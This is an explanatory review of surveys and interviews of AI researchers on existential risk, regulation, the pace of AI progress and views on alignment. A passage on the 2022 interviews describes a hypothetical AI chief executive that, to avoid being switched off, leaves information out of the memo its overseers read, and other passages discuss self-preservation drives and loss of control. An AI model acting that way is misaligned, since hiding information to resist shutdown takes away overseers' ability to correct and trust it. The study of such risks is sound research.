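| Who was on the list | Authors from six AI venues | Authors of AI papers on a preprint site |
| People emailed | About 20,000 | 99,516 |
| Payment | $50 | None |
| Started | 15% | 7.6% |
| Reached the end | 14% | 5.3% |
| Responses analysed | 2,778 | 4,260 |

Comparing UCL's 4 per cent response rate with AI Impacts' 15 per cent is a little unfair to UCL. UCL counted only the responses it kept and divided by its whole mailing list, while AI Impacts counted everyone who gave any answer and excluded undeliverable emails. Counting only people who reached the end, AI Impacts' response rate was still more than twice UCL's, as one would expect given that it paid participants and sent many reminders.

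The other complaints vary in strength. O'Donovan and colleagues now describe their list in detail, so the charge that it is not transparent no longer holds. They say they analysed only completed questionnaires from people who had ticked "yes" on a consent form, which seems to be why about 1,060 completed ones are missing from the analysis. It is odd that so many people would finish a survey without consenting to it, and the paper does not explain why. AI Impacts' strongest complaint is about non-response bias. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people who like answering such questions are unlikely to represent the whole field but, unlike AI Impacts in 2023, they do not compare respondents with non-respondents.

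If researchers whose biggest worry is existential risk were only half as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be 6.6 per cent, nearly double the 3.4 per cent in the survey. Most researchers would still be more worried about something else.

O'Donovan and colleagues do not answer the criticisms one by one, but in a footnote to the 2026 paper they direct readers to AI Impacts' response and call it interesting. They object to the questions AI Impacts asks. They argue that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had special access to the future, hides how uncertain and divided the field is, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

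Some criticism of the AI Impacts surveys is overstated. AI Impacts publishes the full spread of answers, which shows plenty of disagreement. In 2023, half of its respondents answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before being asked about extinction. But the survey team still chose those topics. A researcher whose main worry was that nobody outside the field understands AI, as 5 per cent of respondents told UCL, would have had little opportunity to say so.

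### Why the two results need not conflict

Suppose a professor in Lisbon works on synthetic speech. When asked for the chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction or something equally bad, she says 10 per cent, but she rarely thinks about it and has no idea what she could do about it. Suppose also that last spring, a week before a local election, somebody used software built on her research to fake a recording of a candidate.

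A researcher might put existential risk at 10 per cent in the AI Impacts survey, where 51 per cent of respondents gave at least that number. Without changing her mind, she could honestly answer "fake audio in elections" when asked in the UCL survey what worries her most. That answer would be counted under misinformation and not under existential risk.

UCL asked researchers what worries them, and people tend to worry about things that are already happening, that they can picture, and for which they feel partly responsible. It didn't ask them to multiply the chance of each harm by its size. By that measure, a researcher who sees a one-in-ten chance of extinction would rank it far above any number of faked recordings.

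UCL's open question can't distinguish a researcher who thinks extinction impossible from one who thinks it a serious possibility but worries more about something else, since both could give the same answer. It does measure what comes to mind without prompting, which a list of scenarios cannot. AI Impacts asks for a probability, which measures how likely people think an outcome is once somebody has described it to them. A researcher who put the chance of extinction at 10% would give that answer even if she worried about it constantly. Her answer would not show whether she would have raised extinction herself or how much she cares about it compared with everything else.

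If both samples represented the profession, at least 47 per cent of researchers would put existential risk at 10 per cent or more but name something else as their biggest worry. At most about one in fifteen of the researchers who put the risk that high could have named it as their biggest worry.

The survey data show only that few researchers are *most* concerned about the existential threat of AI, so the subtitle of Karanam's article overstates the result when it says the survey "suggests" they are not concerned about it. Her text is more careful, and adds that a larger group worried about whether people could control future AI. AI Impacts concedes that AI researchers often seem to express more concern about other issues than about extinction. The remaining disagreement is largely about which of the two facts deserves attention. The UCL team wants researchers and policymakers to work on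 risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones, but the fact that researchers rank a risk low among their worries is not evidence that it is small.

### Natural language researchers in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. In May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT appeared, respondents agreed or disagreed with a series of controversial statements, rather than estimating probabilities or ranking concerns. Of those who took a side, 36 per cent found it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war.

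"Plausible" is vague enough that a researcher who put the chance at 1 per cent could agree with the statement, while another who put it at 5 per cent could disagree because he took the word to mean "quite likely". Some respondents said they would have agreed if the comparison had been with something milder than nuclear war, so Michael and colleagues conclude that 36 per cent understates how many were seriously concerned about AI's negative effects. Others objected to the idea that AI makes decisions at all, because people choose the data, the design and the uses.

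Women (46 per cent) and people who considered themselves part of an under-represented minority (53 per cent) were more likely than average to find such a catastrophe plausible. The survey team suggests that these groups have seen technology harm people like them, and so have less faith in anybody's ability to manage dangerous technology. If that is right, concern about present harms and concern about catastrophe sometimes have the same cause.

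Respondents who agreed with the nuclear-war statement also tended to have a low opinion of the field, believing that most NLP research is dubious science and that much work on explaining AI systems is on the wrong track. The pattern was weak, accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Still, it fits the idea that some respondents were picturing unreliable software in charge of something important, which would not require AGI.

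Most respondents who found a catastrophe plausible still expected NLP research to have a good effect on the world overall. Twenty-three per cent of all respondents held both views, and 87 per cent expected a good overall effect. Only 58 per cent thought that understanding AGI should be a significant priority for the field, and 57 per cent thought that recent progress was a significant step towards AGI. The team deliberately left AGI undefined and told respondents to use the term however they thought the field should.

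The survey also asked respondents, after each group of statements, to guess what share of their colleagues would agree, choosing from five ranges such as 20 to 40 per cent. They correctly guessed that the field was split near the middle on the two AGI statements, but were much less accurate on others. On average they guessed that 47 per cent of colleagues believed existing methods, scaled up with enough data and computing power, could solve practically any important problem in NLP, when 17 per cent did. They also underestimated by more than 15 percentage points how many colleagues thought the field did good in the world. Respondents who were completely confident in their guesses had the largest average error.

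Professors who tell journalists what "most people in the field" think about AI could therefore be badly wrong, even about people they meet at conferences every year. But only about 5 per cent of the people eligible took the survey, and 73 per cent of those were academics. The sample was not random, and the team recruited partly through social media; 37 per cent of respondents said they had heard about the survey on Twitter. The survey is also four years old, and several generations of AI have appeared since, so the 36 per cent is best treated as a record of opinion before most of the world had used a chatbot.

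### A panel that answered both kinds of question

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times. After each round, the organisers show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons given, without names, and anybody can revise their answers. This study ran three rounds between September and November 2025. It recruited 272 experts, 214 of whom completed all three rounds.

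The panel does not represent academic computer scientists well. Of those who named their type of employer, 45 per cent worked at a university, 24 per cent at another research organisation and 4 per cent at a frontier lab. The team gives no figures by discipline, and the listed authors include people from a philosophy department, a business school and an animal welfare programme. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, also mentions risk managers from financial companies, government policymakers and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes. University computer scientists must therefore be a minority of the panel, but their exact share is unknown.

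To qualify, people also needed at least two years' experience in a relevant role or three substantial contributions on AI governance and risk. Some volunteered through a public form, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these volunteers may be more worried than other experts.

The experts considered 24 risks, from toxic content to environmental damage. For each one they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, the highest being "catastrophic", to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030 if governments and companies added no new safeguards. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For 18 of the 24 risks, their average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe was at least 10 per cent.

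This survey counted much less severe outcomes than the AI Impacts survey, where the median researcher gave a 10 per cent chance to extinction or disempowerment with no time limit, so the comparison makes its results look more alarming than they are. A catastrophe could be any one of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage such as the global collapse of democracy. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005. The team originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. The panel gave false information a 12.8 per cent chance of catastrophe, and some experts may have been thinking only of financial losses.

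The risks also cannot be combined as if they were independent, because a single disaster, such as an AI-assisted attack on power grids, could count under several headings. If they were independent, eighteen risks of 10 per cent each would give an 85 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for an overall probability and warn against inferring one.

The category closest to AGI risk was "dangerous capabilities", which covers AI that could cause mass harm through abilities such as deception, weapons design or copying itself. The harm could result from misuse, an accident or the AI's own goals. The experts gave this category the highest chance of catastrophe, at 21.5 per cent. They gave about 17 per cent to a separate category, AI pursuing its own goals against human wishes. Their estimates fell to about 12 and 9 per cent when they assumed cost-effective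 safeguards were in place.

All the experts also picked the three risks that concerned them most, whether or not they had rated them. This time dangerous capabilities came joint fourth:

| Risk | Experts who put it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Concentration of power | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of a shared sense of reality | 21.6% |
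| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

Random picks would have given each risk 12.5 per cent, so none of these was close to a consensus choice. Dangerous capabilities still got a much higher share than the 3.4 per cent for existential risk in the UCL survey, but the category is broader, and these experts were risk specialists choosing three items from a list.

Overreliance on AI also changed rank, from twentieth out of 24 when the experts judged severity to eighth when they chose their top concerns. This may be partly because only people with relevant expertise judged the severity of each risk, while everybody chose top concerns. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside a person's own field may also seem more striking, or that people care about things the severity scale left out. The experts had just spent weeks estimating probabilities, but their top concerns were not simply the risks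 with the highest estimates.

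## Polls on what governments should do

In 2023 the news site Axios, the polling company Generation Lab and Syracuse University polled computer science professors at leading American universities about AI regulation, in the summer and again in October. Only professors took part, so these polls are more direct evidence of academic opinion than surveys of conference authors. But they are three years old, and the best-known AI system at the time was GPT-4.

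### The summer 2023 poll

Generation Lab ran the poll by email between 14 July and 6 August 2023. Axios' *Exclusive survey* reports answers from 213 professors at 65 of the country's top 100 computer science programmes. The table shows who they wanted to regulate AI. Syracuse University's *Experts Say Federal Agency or Global Organization Should Govern AI* (2023) gives the separate figures for professors who thought regulation impossible or wrong.

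| Who should regulate AI | Share of professors |
|---|---|
| A new federal agency | 37% |
| A global organisation or treaty | 22% |
| Congress | 16% |
| Nobody can regulate it | 14% |
| The White House | 4% |
| The private sector | 3% |
| Nobody should regulate it | 3% |

In total, 79 per cent chose a public body of some kind, and only 3 per cent objected to regulation in principle. The 14 per cent who thought regulation impossible are harder to classify as supporters or opponents, because some may wish it were possible. Regulation was also the most common answer when the pollsters asked what would move AI in a positive direction.

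Axios and Syracuse University summarised the poll results differently. Axios reported in its headline that experts favour a new American agency. Cyrus Beschloss, the chief executive of Generation Lab, said the most interesting result was how much they preferred one to Congress, the president or a global charter. But more respondents chose one of those three (42 per cent) than chose the agency (37 per cent). Syracuse University combined the agency and the global organisation and announced that a majority wanted one or the other.

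The options also overlap. Only Congress can create a federal department, so a professor who ticked "Congress" may have wanted it to create one. The poll is good evidence that professors wanted some public authority to regulate AI, but it doesn't reliably show which one. Axios cautions that these professors may know more about the technology than about politics.

Respondents had little faith in any individual to deal with AI. President Biden was the most trusted, at 9 per cent, slightly ahead of the technology executives Sundar Pichai, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Donald Trump got 1 per cent.

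### Whether the professors expected AI to escape control

Beschloss also told Axios that "a human-crushing AI is not a concern to most" of the smartest people in the debate. One of the poll's questions partly tests this claim. About one in five professors said AI would "definitely" stay under human control. The rest thought either that it would probably stay under control or that it would probably or definitely get out of control.

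Axios gives no percentages for that split. If it was roughly even, about 40 per cent of the professors expected AI to escape human control, 40 per cent thought it probably wouldn't, and 20 per cent ruled it out. Around 60 per cent would then have expected people to keep control, so a majority would have agreed with Beschloss.

However, people can think a disaster will probably not happen and still have good reason to worry about it. In the AI Impacts survey that October, 47 per cent of researchers put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10 per cent or more, and most of them could have answered "probably not" to the professors' question without contradicting themselves.

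The control question doesn't show that 40 per cent feared a catastrophe either. AI could get out of control without causing one, as a computer worm does when it spreads faster than people can remove it. A professor who pictured something like that might have answered "probably" without being worried. Beschloss's remark goes beyond the evidence, and so would a headline that 40 per cent of professors expect AI to destroy humanity.

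### The October 2023 poll

Between 25 and 30 October 2023, the same partners polled 216 professors. According to Axios' *Expert survey*, 56 per cent called the leaders of AI companies somewhat or extremely disingenuous in their calls for regulation. Critics had argued that the large companies wanted rules that new competitors would struggle to afford. Axios concluded more broadly that most experts see these executives as dishonest and untrustworthy, although the professors had judged only the executives' calls for regulation.

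Professors can doubt the executives' motives and still want regulation. The summer poll suggests that many did, since only 3 per cent wanted to leave AI to the private sector. The 56 per cent figure is therefore not evidence that those professors oppose government action or think the executives are wrong about the risks.

The pollsters then asked which single aspect of AI regulation should come first. Misinformation led with 34 per cent, followed by national security with 20 per cent. Job protection (5 per cent) and elections (4 per cent) came last. The remaining 37 per cent chose options whose shares Axios did not publish. If loss of control was one of these options, between about 5 and 20 per cent of the professors put it first, because it ranked below national security and above job protection.

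"National security" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to viruses designed with AI or to keeping ahead of China. Misinformation is clearer, because faked videos and articles already existed. In the same poll, 95 per cent described AI's ability to fake video and audio as at least moderately advanced.

A majority also supported government action that would help the AI industry rather than slow it down. Fifty-five per cent favoured, or leaned towards, using the Defense Production Act to create a national stockpile of computing chips to prevent shortages.

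Of the professors, 72 per cent were somewhat or extremely optimistic about "where we will land with AI in the end". A similar share of respondents to that month's AI Impacts survey, 68 per cent, thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, though many of them still saw at least a small chance of disaster. Some professors may have been optimistic because they expected governments to regulate AI.

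### How reliable the two polls are

Generation Lab collects professors' contact details from universities to build its survey lists, so nobody could volunteer for these polls. It also pays those who complete a survey. These are sensible precautions, but the published accounts do not give the number of professors invited, so outsiders cannot calculate a response rate or judge how much non-response bias might have affected the answers. About three professors answered from each department, and large departments have dozens.

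The accounts also differ on small details. For the summer poll, Generation Lab's *A.I. Experts Survey* reports 218 respondents, while Axios and Syracuse University report 213. Syracuse University also gives a start date one day later. For the October poll, Axios reports 67 programmes, while Generation Lab's *AI Expert Survey* reports and lists 65. The list includes the University of North Carolina School of the Arts, presumably by mistake, since it trains dancers and musicians.

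Five extra respondents could move a result by about two percentage points at most. Chance could move it further, because even a random sample of 213 has a margin of error of up to seven points either way. The 79 per cent support for a public regulator would still be a clear majority with an error that size, but the order of some less popular options is uncertain. The unknown response rate is the biggest weakness, because professors with strong views on AI policy have more reason to answer a poll about it.

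### What the regulation would be for

People who support regulating AI do not always do so because of AGI. In the summer poll, if about 40 per cent of the professors expected AI to escape control and 79 per cent wanted a public regulator, then at least 39 per cent wanted the regulator without expecting AI to escape control. They could still have considered loss of control a serious possibility, but many of them had other reasons for wanting rules. Sixty-two per cent of the professors thought AI would increase racial, gender and economic disparities. More of them worried about discrimination and bias (42 per cent) than about mass unemployment (22 per cent).

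Researchers gave similar answers when AI Impacts asked them in December 2024 how concerning various scenarios were over the next thirty years. Portfolio reports that 83 per cent thought AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77 per cent thought the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69 and 72 per cent said so of dangerous groups getting powerful tools such as engineered viruses, of authoritarian rulers controlling their populations, and of growing inequality, and 46 per cent said so of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

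Forty-six per cent is a lot of concern about loss of control, but a government that acted on this list in order would deal with deepfakes long before rogue AI. Requiring companies to label artificial videos, for example, would do nothing to keep a powerful system under control. A requirement to test systems before release might help with both problems, depending on what companies had to test for. Poll questions about "regulation" alone do not distinguish between these two requirements.

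A survey by AAAI, the association whose Fellows Etzioni had polled in 2016, gives more recent evidence that academics support regulation. AAAI ran the survey for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025), which 24 senior researchers, including Stuart Russell, Oren Etzioni and Thomas Dietterich, worked on between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025. The survey received 475 responses. Sixty-seven per cent of respondents gave a university as their main affiliation and 19 per cent a corporate research environment. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

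About 61 per cent of respondents backed regulation as a way to make AI safer, fewer than backed education (74 per cent) or technical research (72 per cent). Respondents could back several approaches, so these figures are not comparable with the single-choice results in the Axios polls. Respondents again saw misinformation (75 per cent) and privacy (59 per cent) as the most pressing ethical challenges. In written comments, some asked for legal accountability and enforceable safety standards, while others thought regulation would achieve little because nobody upholds existing standards.

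The 61 per cent figure comes from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Most of the percentages in the ethics and safety chapter correspond to whole numbers of people out of 160, which suggests that about a third of the 475 respondents answered that part. Those who did probably care more about ethics and safety than their colleagues, so support for regulation could be lower among the rest.

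In the late-2025 Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, risk specialists assigned the most responsibility for the 24 risks they considered to companies that develop general-purpose AI and to governance bodies, meaning governments, regulators and standards organisations. They judged users and the general public to be the most vulnerable. They estimated that five risks had a greater than one in ten chance of catastrophe by 2030 even with practical safeguards in place: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power.

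These specialists evidently did not think companies could be left to manage the risks alone. But university computer scientists were a minority of the panel, and people who work on AI governance are unlikely to conclude that it is unnecessary. Some surveys don't cover governments at all. In 2023, GovAI's *New Survey* asked experts only what the companies building AGI should do.

### Limits on research itself

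Regulation usually restricts people other than researchers, who may answer differently when a rule would apply to their own work. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences about such rules. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 59 per cent supported review before publication for work with some chance of harmful effects. Most also supported openness in general. Eighty-four per cent thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22 per cent thought they must always share the trained model.

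The order is sensible if the aim is to prevent misuse, because a trained model is ready to use, unlike a description of methods. The 59 per cent figure is not evidence of support for government censorship, since the reviewers could be colleagues at the same university or conference.

The researchers objected more strongly to weapons work. Fifty-eight per cent strongly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's decision, and 31 per cent said they would resign, or threaten to, over such work. Only 6 per cent strongly opposed work on military logistics. The survey is now mostly of historical interest, but it shows that many researchers accepted restrictions on some kinds of work before ChatGPT existed, for reasons that had little to do with AGI.

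AAAI also raised the more drastic option of halting AGI research until people can fully control the resulting systems. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* reports that a smaller but notable share of respondents supported a halt, while the majority either opposed one or believed nobody could enforce it. If the United States and China agreed on a way to inspect each other's data centres, researchers who think a halt would be right but unenforceable might change their minds, but those who think it would be wrong would not.

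Seventy-six per cent of the AAAI respondents also thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, refers only to language models, but the question covered every current approach. This doubt could help explain why most respondents did not back a halt, since stopping research seems less urgent if the decisive ideas are still missing. The question was not about timing, however, so respondents could still have expected those ideas soon.

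AAAI also asked respondents to choose between two priorities. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 77 per cent preferred designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23 per cent preferred pursuing AGI directly. The choice is lopsided, because hardly anyone wants a system with unacceptable risks, and someone could pursue AGI while insisting on an acceptable balance. Still, the result suggests that most of these researchers do not regard AGI as the purpose of their field. A government that restricted AGI projects but left other AI research alone might meet less resistance from them than their opposition to a halt implies.

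### How fast AI should develop

AI Impacts has asked researchers what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them feel most optimistic for humanity's future. Its 2023 results, published in *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, are based on 675 answers. The table compares these results with the December 2024 results that Portfolio reports.

| Preferred pace | October 2023 | December 2024 |
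|---|---|---|
| Faster | 38% | 34% |
| Current speed | 27% | 29% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% | about 25% |
| Much slower | 5% | 9% |

The share who preferred slower progress stayed at about a third. The share who wanted much slower progress grew but was still less than one in ten. Support for faster progress fell by four points, which is small enough to be chance.

AI Impacts told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removes the objection that only careful developers would obey a slowdown. The 34 per cent who wanted slower progress may therefore include researchers who would welcome a worldwide slowdown but oppose any that their own government could impose. Support for a real policy could be well below that figure. On the other hand, researchers content with the current speed might still want strict safety rules.

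Researchers' views on extinction risk are only loosely connected to their views on policy. In December 2024, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10 per cent or more, and 34 per cent preferred slower progress. Even if everyone who preferred slower progress also saw a risk that high, that leaves 17 per cent of respondents, a third of the concerned group, who saw such a risk and did not want AI to slow down. They might expect AI to cure diseases that would otherwise kill millions, or think that a few more years would not make AI any safer.

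Researchers agreed much more about safety research, with 72 per cent wanting more of it. It is the easiest measure for them to support, because it takes nothing away from them and some of them could apply for the money. It also appeals to people who disagree about when AGI will arrive, since someone who expects it in six years and someone who expects it in sixty can both want to know how to control it. Governments that want a policy with broad academic backing could start by funding this research, although companies fund it too and the 72 per cent figure does not show who researchers think should pay.

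In the University College London survey of June and July 2024, four in ten respondents disagreed with developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29 per cent were in favour (Tech Brew, 2025). Some of those who disagreed were presumably happy with the existing pace, so this is not evidence of greater support for a slowdown than AI Impacts found.

More recent answers lean further towards caution. In the October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, 39 per cent wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced AI systems and another 16 per cent wanted a temporary pause, according to Playtech. About 25 per cent wanted to keep the current pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) combines those who wanted a slowdown or a pause as "more than half" of those questioned.

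The two groups together total about 56 people. Even if Cybernews had sampled at random, the true share could be from about 45 to 65 per cent, so the poll cannot show that most researchers want to slow down or pause. Playtech gives the respondents' regions (44 per cent were in Europe) but not how many worked at universities.

The 55 per cent in the Cybernews poll and the 34 per cent in the AI Impacts survey do not show that opinion swung sharply in two years, because the questions differed. Cybernews asked about the most advanced systems, while AI Impacts asked about AI progress in general. A researcher who wants better medical software sooner could easily also want a pause on the most advanced systems. There are still reasons to expect some change in opinion. By the time of the Cybernews poll, AI systems had become far more capable, and current and former employees of AI companies had been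 warning publicly about loss of control.

Thirty per cent of respondents found it very plausible that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and a further 33 per cent somewhat plausible. But when they chose the greatest risk of the next ten years, 38 per cent picked people misusing AI and 28 per cent picked its effects on society, such as concentrated power and weakened institutions. Only 20 per cent picked AI systems pursuing goals their designers did not intend.

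A researcher who wants a slowdown because of cyberattacks may be satisfied once companies can prevent them, while one who fears loss of control may want it to last until someone solves a scientific problem. The results also don't show who respondents think should be responsible for the slowdown. A voluntary agreement between companies could satisfy some of the 55 per cent, but others might accept only a law.

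## Interviews about the reasons behind the views

Interviewers can ask researchers for the reasons that polls usually leave out. They can also find out whether researchers had thought about the subject before the interview, and which objections they still hold after a follow-up question.

### Ninety-seven interviews in 2022

Gates (2022), then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed AI researchers over Zoom in February and March 2022, about nine months before ChatGPT appeared. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, 97 researchers took part. Gates's team chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to the NeurIPS or ICML conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. The invitation offered payment and did not mention AI safety. Few people replied, which Gates admits biased the sample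 towards friendly people.

About three-quarters of the interviewees worked or studied at universities. Thirty-eight were doctoral students and only 15 were professors of any rank, so the interviews mostly record the views of young academics.

Each conversation centred on two arguments, illustrated with an imaginary AI chief executive whose owners tell it to maximise profit without exploiting anyone or running out of money. The first, which researchers call the alignment problem, is that nobody knows how to express such wishes precisely enough for a machine, so a highly intelligent system will pursue something slightly different, and this is dangerous. In the second, the AI notices that its plans fail whenever people switch it off. Nobody programmed it to value survival, but it can't make a profit while it is off, so it leaves information out of the memo that people read before approving its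 plans.

| Argument | Answered | Accepted it at some point | Rejected it at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will not do exactly what its designers intended, and this is dangerous | 95 | 55 | 58 |
| AI will have an incentive to avoid being shut down, and this is dangerous | 91 | 55 | 51 |

The last two columns overlap because people hedged or changed their minds as they talked. At least 18 researchers both accepted and rejected the first argument within the hour. In all, 58 per cent accepted it at some point, but at most 39 per cent did so without also rejecting it. Among university researchers who answered both questions, 44 per cent accepted both arguments at some point.

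Some interviewees thought researchers would solve the alignment problem in the normal course of developing AI. Others said that people have conflicting goals too, that companies would test their systems before release, or that AI does not need to match human wishes perfectly. Interviewees most often responded to the shutdown argument by saying that nobody would design an AI's goals that way, or that people or other AI systems would be watching it.

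Many of these objections are predictions about how carefully people will behave. Researchers often assumed that companies, governments or society in general had safety under control, or would by the time it mattered. A researcher who dismisses the danger because companies will test their systems may be assuming that a law will require the tests, in which case her low estimate of the risk is not an argument against that law.

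Seventeen interviewees thought misuse was a bigger problem than AI with the wrong goals, and eleven thought AGI was less dangerous than other large-scale threats. Russia invaded Ukraine while the interviews were under way, and Gates thinks the war influenced the comparison.

Three-quarters of the interviewees said at some point in the interview that AGI would arrive eventually, but only about a third of those expected it within 50 years. Twenty-two per cent said it would never arrive, most commonly because they couldn't see how the progress so far would lead to it. Some told Gates that machines would lack human creativity, that intelligence needs a body, or that scientists would first have to understand the brain completely.

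*Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, a later analysis of the same interviews, concludes that people rarely worry about AI risk unless they think AGI will happen. But people who expect AGI do not necessarily worry about the risk, since most of those who rejected at least one of the two arguments still expected AGI.

People who accepted the alignment argument were no keener to work on the problem than those who didn't. Among the 50 people who gave answers on both points, about a third of each group were interested in alignment research or already doing it. Those who weren't interested often said that the problem wasn't theirs, or that they would want to see examples of it in existing systems first.

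Many of the researchers interviewed had hardly considered the subject before. Gates reports that most had not thought about what the world might look like in 50 years, since their profession gives them no incentive to. Seventy-six per cent had heard of AI safety, but only 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment. Of the 30 people who said at some point that AGI would never happen, nine also gave an estimate of when it would. When researchers like these answer a survey question about extinction, they are probably working out a number on the spot, and even a sincere answer can change by the end of the conversation.

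### Two pictures of AI

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, turned the objections from 42 of Gates's interviews into survey statements that other experts could agree or disagree with. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Field ran the survey during a summer fellowship in Cambridge, apparently in 2024, and emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of NeurIPS papers. About 10 per cent (111 people) responded, and two-thirds of them were academics. Most of the AI safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship.

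The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed with each statement, and average scores from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Agreed | Academics' average | Safety researchers' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 4.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.35 | 3.71 |
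| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 3.18 | 1.86 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 3.09 | 2.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 1.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.29 | 2.14 |

If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and also that these risks are overstated. The two views are compatible, and the 2023 AI Impacts survey found a similar mix.

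Field sees two outlooks behind the answers. People who picture AI as a controllable tool tend to think the risks are overstated and somebody can always switch it off, and they want AGI sooner. People who picture it as an uncontrollable agent expect it to develop a drive for self-preservation and want more caution. This suggests that many of these experts disagree mainly about what kind of thing AGI would be, and only secondarily about how dangerous it is.

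The evidence for two separate camps is weaker because it consists of correlations between answers, which can occur without two distinct groups. The academics' average answers are also near the middle of the scale on most statements, which could mean that they are evenly split or that many are undecided.

Respondents who wanted AGI soon agreed more with the statement that we can always turn AIs off (an average of 3.4) than those who would never build it (1.8). If confidence in the off switch is part of why the first group wants AGI soon, experiments on whether AI systems resist shutdown could change their minds about policy.

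In written comments, respondents gave reasons that the statements did not cover. One thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another complained that the United States was copying Europe's restrictions on AI while enemy nations overtook it.

### Whether learning about the risk causes concern

Respondents who knew more about AI safety tended to be more worried. Field asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to preserve themselves and acquire resources. Those more familiar with the term agreed less that the risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Familiarity accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers.

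Seventy per cent of academics had never heard of the term or had only heard of it. (The abstract gives 21 per cent as the share of experts who had heard of it, but in the detailed results this is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

Concern about AI could easily lead people to read about AI safety, rather than the other way round, since people who find the whole idea silly have little reason to read about it. Safety researchers alone could also produce much of the pattern, because they know the vocabulary and chose the job out of concern. The averages in the table are consistent with a group of just seven safety researchers. If those seven scored two points higher than everybody else on the five-point familiarity scale, they would produce a correlation of roughly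 −0.16, even if familiarity made no difference among the other respondents. Recalculating the correlation without them would be a simple check.

Field also ran a small experiment to test whether reading a short text changed respondents' views. Respondents read one of four texts, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention AGI. Concern rose slightly, but too little to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The result is decent evidence that a single article does not change many sceptics' minds, but it does not rule out that months of study would.

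The 2022 interviews are another partial test of whether prior knowledge matters, because the interviewer explained the arguments to everybody. Prior knowledge made only a modest difference. Roughly 53 per cent of those who had never heard of AI alignment accepted the alignment argument, compared with 64 per cent of those who had. Of the 55 people who accepted it, 30 were new to the term.

Five or six months later, 51 per cent of those who answered a follow-up email said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. The email did not include a question about which way their beliefs had moved. People who had not accepted the alignment argument were more likely to report a lasting effect, so the 51 per cent should not be read as the share whom the interviews persuaded to accept it.

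The clearest sign that persuasion works comes from a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. About 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for another 35, and the audience asked questions at the end. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study of the event, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which compares 89 people's answers before and after it.

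The median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. This overstates the shift, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one. The average rose by about six points, and 61 per cent did not change their answer. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 per cent.

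Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them. Before the event, people who knew more about the subject did not give significantly higher estimates than those who knew less. This counts somewhat against the idea that people who know more are always more concerned, although people who choose to attend such a talk may all be concerned already.

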